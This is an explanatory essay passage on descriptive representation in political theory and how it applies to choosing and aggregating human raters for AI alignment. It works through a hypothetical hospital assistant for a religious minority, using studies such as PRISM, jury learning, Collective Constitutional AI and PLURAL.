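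An AI assistant raises many new issues. For example, a son might log in with his mother's password and ask about her prognosis. The minority's council has probably never discussed what should happen then, but a member who has nursed a parent through a terminal illness may well anticipate the problem.

Exclusion from power has effects that last after the law changes. If few members of a group hold office, people of all backgrounds may conclude that its members are unfit to govern. Mansbridge compares this with sport. Once American schools funded girls' teams and women athletes appeared in the news, being female no longer implied being unathletic, even for women who never played. She cares most about changing the minds of the advantaged group, because its members have more power. The argument needs historical evidence, such as a past denial of the vote. But publicly describing a group as disadvantaged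 can undermine its members' claim that they are already equal citizens.

Descriptive representation can also make a government more legitimate in the eyes of people it used to exclude. If they see members of their group taking part in decisions, they may feel as if they had been present themselves and accept decisions that go against them. When Anita Hill's allegations of sexual harassment emerged during Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court, a photograph showed five congresswomen charging up the Senate steps to demand a delay. Some women felt represented by it in a way they could not have felt with a photograph of congressmen.

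### What it costs

Mansbridge considers essentialism the greatest drawback of choosing representatives by group. If only women can represent women, there must be something that all women share and no man has. By the same reasoning, women cannot represent men, and any woman represents all women equally well. Movements against domination have made this mistake too. Some Black feminists objected to a sisterhood modelled on white middle-class women, but then wrote as if Black women had a single standpoint.

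Her remedy is to justify descriptive representation by a group's history. She would ask why the group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have deliberately kept them out. This argument stops applying once the barriers are gone, unlike an argument from women's nature, which would be permanent.

The hospital could say that it needs a member of the faith on the team because staff have overridden these patients' wishes in the past and many of the patients no longer confide in doctors. This is a better reason than saying that only believers understand believers, because the hospital can check it and because it may one day stop being true.

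Shared membership can also make people less vigilant. One Black congressman told Swain that his voters were so loyal that he could get away with almost anything. Mansbridge expects competition to help, because voters can compare candidates when several are Black or female. A related objection is that such representatives play a symbolic role and do not answer to the group. Kamgain Mafoko (2025) addresses this objection and defends them as essential for countering marginalisation.

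Other drawbacks depend on the method. Separate institutions for a group may weaken its ties with everyone else. Drawing electoral districts around Black voters can produce a few more Black representatives but cause sympathetic white ones to lose seats elsewhere.

For these reasons, Mansbridge prefers arrangements that are easy to change. She ranks quotas in a constitution as the most rigid, followed by quotas in ordinary law. Voluntary party targets are more flexible, and practical help, such as training and funding for candidates or childcare for elected officials, is the most flexible. In 1999, she called permanent quotas static and highly essentialising.

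Six years later, in *Quota Problems*, Mansbridge (2005) was more willing to accept quotas. She wrote that the presence of women in politics had by then improved outcomes for women in every country where the effect had been measured, and that no country could achieve significant representation of women without some kind of quota. She advised governments to use the most flexible kind, because the need for quotas should shrink as conditions improve, and to explain the reasons for them in non-essentialist terms. She still expected quotas to increase essentialist beliefs, but thought a concerted campaign could limit the worst effects.

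If the hospital reserves two seats on the design team for members of the minority, it can easily follow this advice by publishing its reasons and setting a date to review the arrangement.

### Choosing among members

Even when a group needs one of its own members to represent it, some members will do this better than others. Dovi (2002), in *Preferable descriptive representatives*, asks whether just any woman, Black or Latino representative will do, and argues that we can and should state criteria for choosing. Her criterion is that a good descriptive representative has strong mutual relationships with dispossessed subgroups of the disadvantaged group.

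Suppose the chairman of the minority's council, a retired surgeon, volunteers for the design team. He knows the hospital and the scriptures, but he has little contact with recent arrivals who speak another language, or with women who want to hear their own diagnosis but are afraid to say so at home. Dovi's criterion counts against him. Because the relationship has to be mutual, the hospital shouldn't rely on his account of it, but can ask the women whether they know him and would bring him a problem.

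This avoids some of the essentialism, because it depends on a person's relationships instead of a trait that all members supposedly share. But somebody has to decide which subgroups are dispossessed and whose ties to them are strong enough. Dovi acknowledges that some thinkers believe nobody can, or should, set such criteria. Someone who judges authenticity can easily end up doing what Phillips calls policing. Mansbridge mentions that some African Americans did not see General Colin Powell as a descriptive representative, partly because of his West Indian background and partly because of his language, bearing and politics. Voters may reasonably doubt that a candidate will act as they would wish, but it would be much worse for an official to rule that he isn't Black enough.

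Criteria of this kind also raise a problem of fairness. Dovi and Wolbrecht (2023) point out in *Reevaluating the Contingent “Yes”* that the criteria hold women and minorities to standards that politicians from privileged groups don't have to meet. But dropping the criteria makes it harder to explain why the presence of these groups matters.

It is probably best to let the group decide who speaks for it, based on conduct. The Congressional Black Caucus and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed Clarence Thomas's nomination although he is Black, and many women's groups decided not to support candidates just because they were women. Mansbridge regards both decisions as milestones. Neither required anyone to rule on who was really Black or really a woman. A hospital choosing its adviser should likewise ask whom she talks to and what she has done for them, not how devout she is.

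### A shared starting point

One objection to group representation is that the members disagree, so there is nothing to represent. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young accepts that members of the same group usually differ widely on political ideology. She argues that groups have no identities of their own, and that individuals build their identities from the positions they occupy.

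Young nevertheless wants groups to have representatives, and explains why in the next chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), translated into Portuguese as *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (Young, 2006). Young distinguishes between interests, opinions and social perspectives. A person's interests are what she needs in order to live as she wishes, and her opinions are her judgments about what is right or what others should do. Her perspective consists of the experiences, questions and assumptions that her position in society gives her. She starts reasoning from these, but they don't determine her conclusions.

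Two patients from the minority may both have had a doctor speak to the family's eldest son instead of to them. One concludes that the hospital should ask each family who its spokesman is, so that at least the right relative hears. The other wants the doctor to speak to her alone. Their opinions conflict, but both know to ask whom the doctor looks at when he speaks, a question the design team might never think of.

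The social position of the woman on the team qualifies her to bring questions and experiences that the others lack, but not to report what the patients want, because her opinion is only one of many. The team has to ask the patients to learn how many of them want the family told first.

Young also describes representation as a relationship over time between people who remain different from one another. Constituents authorise the representative, who acts on her own judgment and then returns to account for it. Young rejects the idea that a representative takes her constituents' place and acts exactly as they would. No single person could do that for thousands of others, whatever they had in common. On this view, it does not matter that the hospital's adviser is better educated than most of the patients, but it would be a serious objection if she had not spoken to any of them since her appointment.

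Appealing to perspectives may still bring back a weaker form of essentialism. The Clayman Institute for Gender Research reports that Wendy Salkin has asked whether appeals to members' special knowledge reinforce the belief that they share an essential identity, and that she also worries about leaving them to do all the explaining. Young can reply that a perspective comes from people's circumstances, not their nature. But members' circumstances also vary, and someone who joined the religion last year may never have sat in that consulting room.

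### From membership to probable experience

In 2023, the journal *Politics & Gender* published a collection of reassessments of the "contingent yes". Several shift attention from membership to members' experiences. Mansbridge had already observed in 1999 that a legislator with a background in farming is, to that extent, a descriptive representative of farmers. In the new collection, Magda Hinojosa and Kendall Funk emphasise shared experience over visible characteristics, and Christina Xydias asks which experiences matter for which issues.

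In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) welcomes both points. She adds that an experience can unconsciously shape what a representative notices. For example, a legislator whose relative has had cancer may be more inclined to support cancer research.

This makes descriptive representation a matter of probability. Members of a group are more likely to have had certain experiences, and people with those experiences are more likely to notice certain problems. Either link can fail in a particular case, and neither requires members to share an essence. Researchers can also test both links, which they cannot do with a claim about essence.

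If experience is what matters, the hospital could ask about it directly and ignore religion, but this would change who qualifies. Suppose that 70% of the minority's patients and 20% of other patients have seen a relative hear a diagnosis before the patient did, and that the minority makes up 5% of all patients. Only about 16% of the people with this experience would then belong to the minority, so a panel chosen for experience alone would consist mostly of outsiders. They might understand the problem well, but patients who distrust the hospital might not confide in them. It therefore makes sense to choose panel members by membership in the minority when the aim is to overcome mistrust, and by experience when the aim is to understand a particular problem.

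Other contributors identify limits to descriptive representation. Katherine Tate notes that Black constituents feel better represented by Black representatives but do not trust the political system more, which weakens the argument from legitimacy. She adds that Black and women representatives often moderate their demands to win re-election. Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo distinguish deliberate exclusion from exclusion that persists out of habit, and Mansbridge concedes that she had paid too little attention to cases where only power can counter power. Better communication will not help much against people who are keeping a group out on purpose. Mansbridge has also become far more favourable to some quotas, at least outside the United States.

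Lara Greaves and Jennifer Curtin, writing about Indigenous representation in New Zealand, identify a case in which Mansbridge's "yes" should not be contingent. Mansbridge agrees that if a treaty gives a people a specific right to representation, and does not violate human rights, that people should always be represented by its own members. Her four contexts then hardly matter. An AI developer working under such a treaty could not decide case by case whether it needed members to speak for the group.

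Mansbridge also now puts more weight on two-way contact between representatives and constituents. Ideally, they would keep talking and adjust to one another, which she calls recursive representation. Members of a group also need to talk among themselves. Nadia Brown and her colleagues studied how Black women in Congress use caucuses, including one on Black maternal health. In a caucus like this, people with similar experiences can develop ideas before having to defend them to an indifferent or hostile audience.

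### What survives when members only rate responses

These theorists were writing about people who hold seats and make speeches. In alignment research, a member of a group often has a much narrower task, which is to read two chatbot responses alone and mark the better one. Mansbridge's evidence comes from politics, so we can only infer how far the case for descriptive representation applies to this task.

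Whether a rater speaks for her group or only for herself depends on her instructions. If ten members of the minority each mark the response they would want for themselves, about six will choose "family first". If the instructions ask which response their community would prefer, all ten may choose "family first". They will be right about the majority, but the 40% who want to hear first will be missing from the data. Developers who want the spread of opinion should therefore ask members for their own preferences.

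Raters who belong to the group should still provide some of the benefit on new issues. Moseley-Braun was reacting to a text that someone else had put before her, and a rater can do the same. She may notice that a response addressed to a dying woman calls her "your mother" throughout, as if only her son could be reading. But Moseley-Braun's vote alone would not have stopped the patent. She changed the result by explaining her objection to colleagues who had not seen the problem. A rater's choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information and does not tell the reward model her reasons. If members of the minority are 5% of the raters and the others prefer the offending response, pooled training will still favour it.

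The rater also has no control over the agenda, because she can only choose between the responses she is given. If neither suggests a private conversation with the patient before the family joins, she can't ask for one, even though she may be the person best placed to see that it is missing.

Less of the benefit that shared membership brings in contexts of mistrust is likely to carry over to raters. That benefit depends on patients bringing their worries to someone they trust, who then passes them on, but no patient knows who the raters are or brings them problems. A member can still pick up signals that outsiders miss, such as a polite phrase that patients have learned to hear as a refusal. But the campaigners who distrusted Bayh rejected a proposal that might have served them well, which suggests that it also matters who is asking. The hospital might gain more by employing members as interviewers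 than as raters.

Ratings mainly aggregate preferences, and Mansbridge thinks outsiders can represent people fairly well when the task is only to aggregate. An outsider who accurately predicted the patients' choices would therefore produce data as good as theirs, and membership would have no special value for the task. But the hospital could confirm the outsider's accuracy only by asking patients. Conflicting preferences should also count in proportion to how many people hold them, which requires representative sampling even if every rater is a member.

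The benefits for a group's standing and for legitimacy depend on its members being visible. Anonymous raters don't show that members of the minority can run a hospital or design software. If the hospital announced that members helped to train its assistant, patients might trust it more. But that trust is the loyalty Swain's congressman described, and it is deserved only if the members could have changed how the assistant behaves.

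Changing the rating task would recover some of what is lost. Raters could give reasons, reject both responses, write a better one and propose questions that the developers had not considered. They could also meet, and discuss difficult cases with patients they know. But in a meeting, a member who wants to hear first may give way to the majority. If the hospital collects private ratings before and after the discussion, it can see whether anyone changed their answer and ask why.

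## Choosing the people whose judgments are collected

Everyone at the hospital may agree that the assistant needs judgments from "representative" patients and still disagree about whom to invite. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) shows that the word has never had a single meaning. It can describe a sample that mirrors a population, a member who is typical of it, or a person who speaks for others. A sample of ten patients that mirrors the minority would have six who want the family told first and four who want to hear first themselves. The typical patient wants the family told first, so a hospital that asks only typical patients misses the 40% who want to hear first themselves. A spokesperson may hold either view, and the hospital would choose her for her knowledge or judgment, not for how common her answer is.

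The US Department of Agriculture once confused these roles when it collected crop statistics. In 1862, the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to select a man of good judgment to estimate the local harvest, and the department soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because their judgment was better than their neighbours'. But their estimates proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled them, and in the 1920s farmers began to report only on their own farms. This made them examples instead of spokespeople, and a man picked for his exceptional judgment was a poor example of an ordinary farmer. Random sampling eventually solved the problem, but Chasalow and Levy note that it also ruled out lasting relationships between the department and its reporters.

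A retired surgeon who chairs a minority's council may be a good spokesman on hospital procedure, but his own preference is weak evidence of what other patients want.

Researchers who look for a typical case risk finding the one they hoped for. Helen and Robert Lynd's *Middletown* (1929), a study of Muncie, Indiana, became a bestseller that many readers took for a portrait of America. The Lynds had looked for a city with few Black and foreign-born residents, and they left Muncie's Black residents out of their results.

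### Samples of paid raters

Many alignment projects treat people as examples of a group and recruit them online. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. The researchers set quotas but could only choose among people who had already signed up.

Participants chose what to discuss with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They also described their values, ethnicity and religion in their own words, and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. Their answers depended on how the researchers asked. The importance people gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with the weight they gave it when explaining which model they preferred, though Kirk and colleagues suspect the task's design may be partly responsible.

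Kirk and colleagues combined two kinds of representative sampling. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they matched samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, aiming for a small-scale copy of each population. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of participants. This included people from a wide range of places, but the share of all 1,500 participants who hold a view isn't the share in any real population. Even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed. The participants as a whole leaned White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

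The hospital would learn little about its minority from a sample like this. The smallest census-matched sample that Prolific offered had 300 people. If 5% of them belonged to the minority, that would be 15 people, and the margin of error on their 60/40 split would be about 25 points either way. The researchers also didn't match the sample on religion, so getting even 15 would depend on members joining Prolific as often as everyone else.

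The hospital could instead invite 300 members and 300 other patients. Some researchers also call this sample representative because it contains enough people from each group, although it no longer mirrors the population. It would give a much better estimate for members. But if the hospital pooled all 600 answers without weighting them, members would count for half the total although they are 5% of the patients.

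No sample can match a population on every characteristic. Chasalow and Levy cite a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a group tries to assemble a congress representing all of humanity. The group cannot decide whether one delegate stands for Uruguayans, cattlemen or men with red beards, and the only perfect congress turns out to be the whole world.

### What changes when different groups do the rating

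In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country. Each person read five prompts with a model's responses and rated every response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

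These raters had much less freedom than Kirk's participants. They could not suggest a better response or choose the subject, since all the prompts concerned gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated responses 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. The percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, which estimates changes in the odds of giving a higher rating, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in rating points. In that case, if half the women rated a response above a certain level of toxicity, about 45% of comparable men would. If half the White participants rated it above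 a certain level of emotional awareness, about 59% of comparable Black participants would.

Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who recruited one conservative and treated that person's ratings as the conservative view would mostly be recording one individual's opinion.

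The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and repeated this with seven base models. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049 (about 5 percentage points). Using White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046, and using women's instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. The differences were small but consistent. Training on a group's ratings of one quality did not significantly affect the other.

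Black participants had given the same responses higher marks for emotional awareness than White participants had, so a model trained on their ratings may have learned that such responses were already good enough. The results therefore don't establish that White participants' ratings produce a more emotionally aware model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but Black users might not agree with them. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model, but not which model each group would prefer.

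How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender. Compared with an untrained model, a model trained on every rating was less toxic by 0.242, while one trained on the majority's verdict for each response was less toxic by only 0.158. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229. Since averaging also leaves one rating per response, the majority vote's poorer result is probably not just due to having less data. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but this meant discarding the roughly 85% of responses on which they disagreed. A hospital could therefore recruit its patients carefully and still lose the 40% when it combines their answers.

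Researchers also select people after recruiting them. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspiciously uniform answers. These checks are sensible, but they may also remove slow readers who misunderstand an instruction. Only 46 of the remaining participants were over 60, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that older adults, conservatives and gender minorities were under-represented. The shortage of older people would be a serious gap for questions about the end of life.

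### Seats on a simulated jury

Developers can also decide whose judgments count after the data are in. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed an algorithm for this and tested it on the moderation of online comments. It works as follows:

1. A practitioner divides the seats on a jury, usually twelve, among people with chosen characteristics. Six might go to women and six to men, or one to a Black woman who is politically independent.
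2. A model learns from past ratings to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment.
3. The program fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator who fits its description, and predicts that person's rating.
4. It averages the jurors' ratings, or takes a majority vote if the answer has to be yes or no.
5. It repeats the draw many times, 100 in the main test, and reports the median jury's verdict along with how much the juries varied.

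The algorithm selects people by group but predicts each person's judgments individually. Gordon and colleagues chose this design to avoid the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from facts about their group. Their dataset held 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. A standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the model given only the annotator's groups was off by 0.81, and one given the annotator's identity was off by 0.61.

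The standard classifier was also much worse for some groups than for others. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model's average errors for the same groups were 0.62 and 0.65. But the jury model uses group labels to make up for having few ratings from each person, so it may treat a member who differs from the rest of her group as more typical than she is.

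The practitioner has most of the power in this choice. Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to compose juries and analysed the choices of sixteen of them. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators. Many of the moderators wanted diversity or gave extra seats to the groups that the comments attacked. A less conscientious moderator could as easily have left those groups out. Gordon and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that others can challenge it.

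The jurors have very little say. They rated some comments for pay, and the software predicts their votes on comments they have never seen. Unlike real jurors, they cannot ask questions, persuade one another or change their minds.

Filling all the seats from the minority wouldn't protect the 40% who want the patient told first either. If twelve randomly chosen minority patients voted on whom the doctor should tell first, "family first" would win about 67% of the time and "patient first" about 16%, and the rest of the votes would be ties. The median verdict would be "family first", even if the algorithm predicted every patient's vote perfectly. The hospital would see the disagreement only if it looked at the individual votes, which the interface displays.

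### Asking a public to write the rules

People can propose the principles a model should follow instead of rating its responses. In Constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write one. The Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic collaborated on the project.

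A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them on race, which its tools did not track. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since pilot participants without that background had produced poor data. This made the process workable, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI systems they have never heard of. The same screening would probably exclude many elderly patients at the hospital.

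Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers had supplied 21 statements as examples, and they removed or rewrote others that were duplicates, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on a constitution can't enable a model to report anything. Participants could raise new issues, unlike Ali's raters, but the researchers decided which of those issues a constitution could address.

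To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues divided participants into clusters with similar voting patterns and calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s).

The score for each statement s is the product of the estimated shares of people in each cluster g who agree with it. If one cluster unanimously rejects a statement, its score is zero, however popular it is in other clusters. The researchers found two clusters and kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which gave the public constitution as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

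Suppose the minority's patients went through this process and formed one cluster for each preference. The statement "The family should hear first" would score 0.095 and fail if 95% of one cluster and 10% of the other agreed with it. "Ask every patient at admission", with 90% and 85% support, would score 0.765 and pass. That is a good rule for the nurse, but the constitution would omit the 60/40 split, so the assistant could not use the constitution to decide what to suggest when a patient is unconscious.

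*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose end up governing the model. This is a little unfair, since the score was designed to stop a large cluster from outvoting a small one, but it fits the case of a group too small to form a cluster. A minority making up 5% of the 1,002 participants would have about 50 members. Even if they all belonged to the smaller cluster, which had 386 people, and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.87 and their objection would make no difference.

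The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it did what participants asked, and *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated how far models trained on a constitution follow any specific principle. A participant could therefore see her rule in the published constitution without knowing whether it had changed the model.

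### Discussion groups and existing text

Developers can also bring members of a community together to talk. STELA (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), which *CALMA* (2025) cites, is a community-centred approach to eliciting norms for AI alignment. In a focus group, the organiser picks the participants and usually the opening questions, but participants can explain their answers and object to the questions. A patient could say that she wants to be told first, with her daughter in the next room, which neither option in the hospital's survey allows. But a focus group is a poor way to measure how common a view is. If five of eight participants prefer "family first", that is very weak evidence about the minority as a whole, and the people who say least may disagree with the rest.

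A cheaper approach is to collect what a community has already written. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains several small language models, each on text meant to represent one community, and connects them to a larger general model. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* explains that the large model can summarise the small models' responses (the Overton aim), choose one of them to follow (the steerable aim), or combine their next-word probabilities (the distributional aim). *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that developers can add a new community without retraining the large model.

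The people who wrote the text did not agree to represent anyone. The developer picks the communities and the sources, and when the system follows a single community, the large model picks which one. The writers were also answering different questions from the ones their text is used to answer. For example, a post in which a woman thanks her sons for dealing with the doctors may be weak evidence of whether she wanted her sons to hear first.

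Online text also gives more weight to members who post more. Suppose the members who want to hear first write three times as much about it as the others, perhaps because they have more to complain about. Then 67% of the posts would favour "patient first", although only 40% of members do. If the other side wrote three times as much, 82% would favour "family first". The developer could correct for this by knowing who wrote each post, but online text rarely comes with that information, and members who never post would still be missing.

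### Recruiting through organisations

Projects that want group members to help design a system, and not just supply data, often recruit them through organisations. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 AI projects with some form of participation and interviewed five researchers. Projects most commonly recruited through contact with organisations, which researchers usually initiated. The interviewees also relied heavily on personal networks. Kim and colleagues selected the interviewees partly from their own networks and interviewed no community groups, so the study describes recruitment only from the researchers' side.

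Organisations are useful for recruiting participants because they know people whom researchers can't reach, and members may trust them when they don't trust a university or a hospital. One researcher said that people can mistake an unexpected offer of payment for marketing, but warned that relying only on personal networks means "talking to the same people with the same interests". Another pointed out that partner organisations have their own agendas.

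Projects leave out some groups because including them is too much trouble. One interviewee regretted leaving out a group whose inclusion could have added years of administrative work, and thought that even a small, biased sample of it would have been better than none. The designers of another of the 37 projects, a tool for healthcare workers, had not recruited patients, partly because patients were hard to involve and would not use the tool directly. The hospital could easily make the same decision, since the nurse rather than the patient types the question.

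Many projects also documented so little about their recruitment that Kim and colleagues could not tell who had recruited the participants or how. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whom the participants might represent.

### How many delegates it takes to hear both sides

The people whom organisations recruit often come in small numbers, so the hospital should work out how many it needs. If it draws k delegates at random from the minority's patients, all of them want the family told first with probability 0.6^k, and all of them want to hear first with probability 0.4^k. The chance that both views are present is therefore

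1 − 0.6^k − 0.4^k.

With one delegate this is zero, so one side always goes unheard. Three delegates give a 72% chance and five give 91%.

The formula assumes that each delegate is an independent draw from the whole group. Suppose the hospital instead asks the minority's council for nominations, and 90% of the people whom the council would think of want the family told first. The chance of hearing both views then falls sharply:

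| Delegates | Random draw from all patients | Nominated by the council |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 48% | 18% |
| 3 | 72% | 27% |
| 5 | 91% | 41% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% |

The council would have to nominate 23 people to give the hospital about the same chance as five randomly chosen patients would. If it nominated only people who agreed with its chairman, no number of nominees would be enough.

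Recruiting through one organisation can make the calculation wrong even when the hospital picks that organisation at random. Suppose the minority has ten congregations of equal size. In six of them everybody wants the family told first, and in the other four everybody wants to be told first themselves. The hospital picks one congregation at random and invites five of its members. Each delegate has a 60% chance of favouring "family first", as in a random draw from all the patients, but the five always agree, so the hospital never hears both views. If it invited one person from each of five randomly chosen congregations, the chance of hearing both would be about 98%. Real congregations are more mixed than this, but like-minded people tend to gather, so the hospital will usually learn more from five delegates if they come from different congregations.

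It is not enough for a panel to include both views. In 26% of random panels of five, exactly one delegate would want to hear first. Mansbridge observed that people voice unpopular views more readily when others present share them, which suggests that this delegate might keep quiet. The panel should not settle the matter by voting either, because in 32% of such panels most delegates would favour "patient first", the opposite of what most patients prefer.

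The hospital would have to draw far more delegates to include rarer views. If 5% of members want a friend to hear first, it would have to draw 59 delegates at random for a 95% chance of including at least one member with that view. It would do better to survey the patients first and then invite some who gave each answer. This guarantees a delegate for every view in the survey, but only on the questions the survey asked.

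The hospital can draw names at random from its patient register, but it can't make anyone take part. Suppose half of the invited patients who want the family told first agree to take part, but only a quarter of those who want to hear first do, because they don't want their relatives to find out. The volunteers would then split 75 to 25 instead of 60 to 40, and the chance that five of them include both views would drop from 91% to 76%. The hospital should record how many people decline and offer private interviews to those who won't join a panel. It may still need the council's help to reach patients who ignore its letters. Because the council helped to choose these patients, the hospital should keep their answers separate from the random sample.

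## Building a model of the group from its members' judgments

The hospital then has to turn its patients' answers into something the assistant can use. Developers have several methods, which rest on different assumptions about how alike a group's members are. Some produce a stereotype even when the data are perfect, with a random sample, honest answers and exactly 60% choosing "family first".

### Why a label alone produces a stereotype

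Suppose the assistant knows only that a patient belongs to the minority, and has to predict her answer. Let Y be the answer (1 for "family first", 0 for "patient first"), G the group label and c the prediction. The expected squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − c)² | G] = Var(Y | G) + (E[Y | G] − c)².

The developer can't change Var(Y | G), the variance among members, but the rest of the error disappears when c equals E[Y | G], the group average. The best single prediction is therefore 0.6 for every member, with an expected error of 0.24. If the assistant has to name one of the two answers, "family first" is the better guess, because it is wrong for 40% of members rather than 60%. Even if nobody involved is prejudiced, a predictor that has only the group label does best by giving every member the same answer.

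The effect is more striking on the ten-point scale used earlier, where members averaged 6, other patients averaged 5, and religion explained about 6% of the variation in scores. The best predictions are 6 for every member and 5 for everyone else, so religion explains 100% of the variation in the predictions. Both averages are correct, but someone who saw only the predictions would conclude that all members agree and that religion alone determines a patient's score.

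The assistant could instead draw its answer at random from the group's distribution, choosing "family first" 60% of the time. This preserves the spread of views but predicts individuals less well. The random answer differs from the patient's own 48% of the time, and the expected squared error doubles to 0.48. Developers who compare methods by their accuracy on individuals will prefer the one that gives every member the same answer. Sampling does better if they compare distributions, because its total variation distance is zero, compared with 0.4 for always answering "family first".

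A model that reports probabilities avoids this conflict. Under log loss, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the patient's actual answer, and reporting 60% and 40% gives the lowest average penalty, 0.67. A model that put 95% on "family first" would have an average penalty of 1.23.

Developers can also give the model more than a group label. Jury learning used each rater's identity, and *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) steers a model with a user's target scores for values such as care and authority. Adding more demographic labels, as DVMap did, leaves the same problem within a smaller group, because the best single answer is then the average of the people who share all the labels.

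### Training on a group's own data

The most direct way to use members' answers is to train a model on them. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this by country in *PLURAL*. They selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and kept the national mix of sex, age and education. They used only questions about what people ought to do. Language models turned each respondent's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the answers and one that conflicts with them. This gave about 500,000 comparisons.

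The researchers then trained a separate model for each of five countries by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones while keeping the model close to its starting point. To test the trained models, they used a language model to rate each one's responses to 900 dilemmas from 1 to 7 on the nine cultural dimensions of GLOBE, a study that scored 62 societies using managers' answers. They compared each model's average ratings with its country's GLOBE scores.

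Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Using real survey answers seems to have helped. With about 5,000 comparisons for India, data built from real respondents cut the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for data built from invented Indian personas.

The five models trained with DPO were much more alike than the five countries. On average, two countries' profiles were 0.494 points apart, while two models' profiles were only 0.089 points apart, or 18% as far. The models therefore understated the differences between countries rather than exaggerating them. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on the preferred responses, retained 23% of the distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the comparisons contained differences between countries that DPO did not recover. All five models also started from the same base model, which probably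 kept them similar.

The remaining error for India was 0.943 points, nearly twice the average distance between two countries. Some of this error may arise because the language model and the managers used the scale differently. Even so, a model's answers can get much closer to India's profile and still be a poor guide to how India differs from Japan.

These tests also don't show whether the models preserved disagreement within a country. Agarwal and colleagues checked that their training data preserved it, but they scored the trained models on country averages, so a model that always gave the average Indian answer would have done very well. The human evaluation has a similar limitation. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan were asked which response was more typical of their country's values, and they picked the trained model's over the original's an estimated 66% of the time, but a caricature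 could also win that comparison. One Japanese evaluator remarked that society there emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model which defaults to the typical values of a user's country risks stereotyping.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training an AI system with a reward model. The reward model gives each response a score, r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to relate scores to choices, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

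P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 60% of patients prefer "family first", its score has to exceed the score of "patient first" by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The reward model still contains the 60/40 split at this stage, since anyone can calculate it from the gap.

However, different kinds of disagreement can produce the same gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap. A gap of 0.405 could come from two camps with strong views or from patients who are nearly indifferent. Their model predicts both a mean and a variance for each response's reward. Comparisons alone can't determine these, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The researchers therefore add labels that place each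 response below, between or above two quality thresholds.

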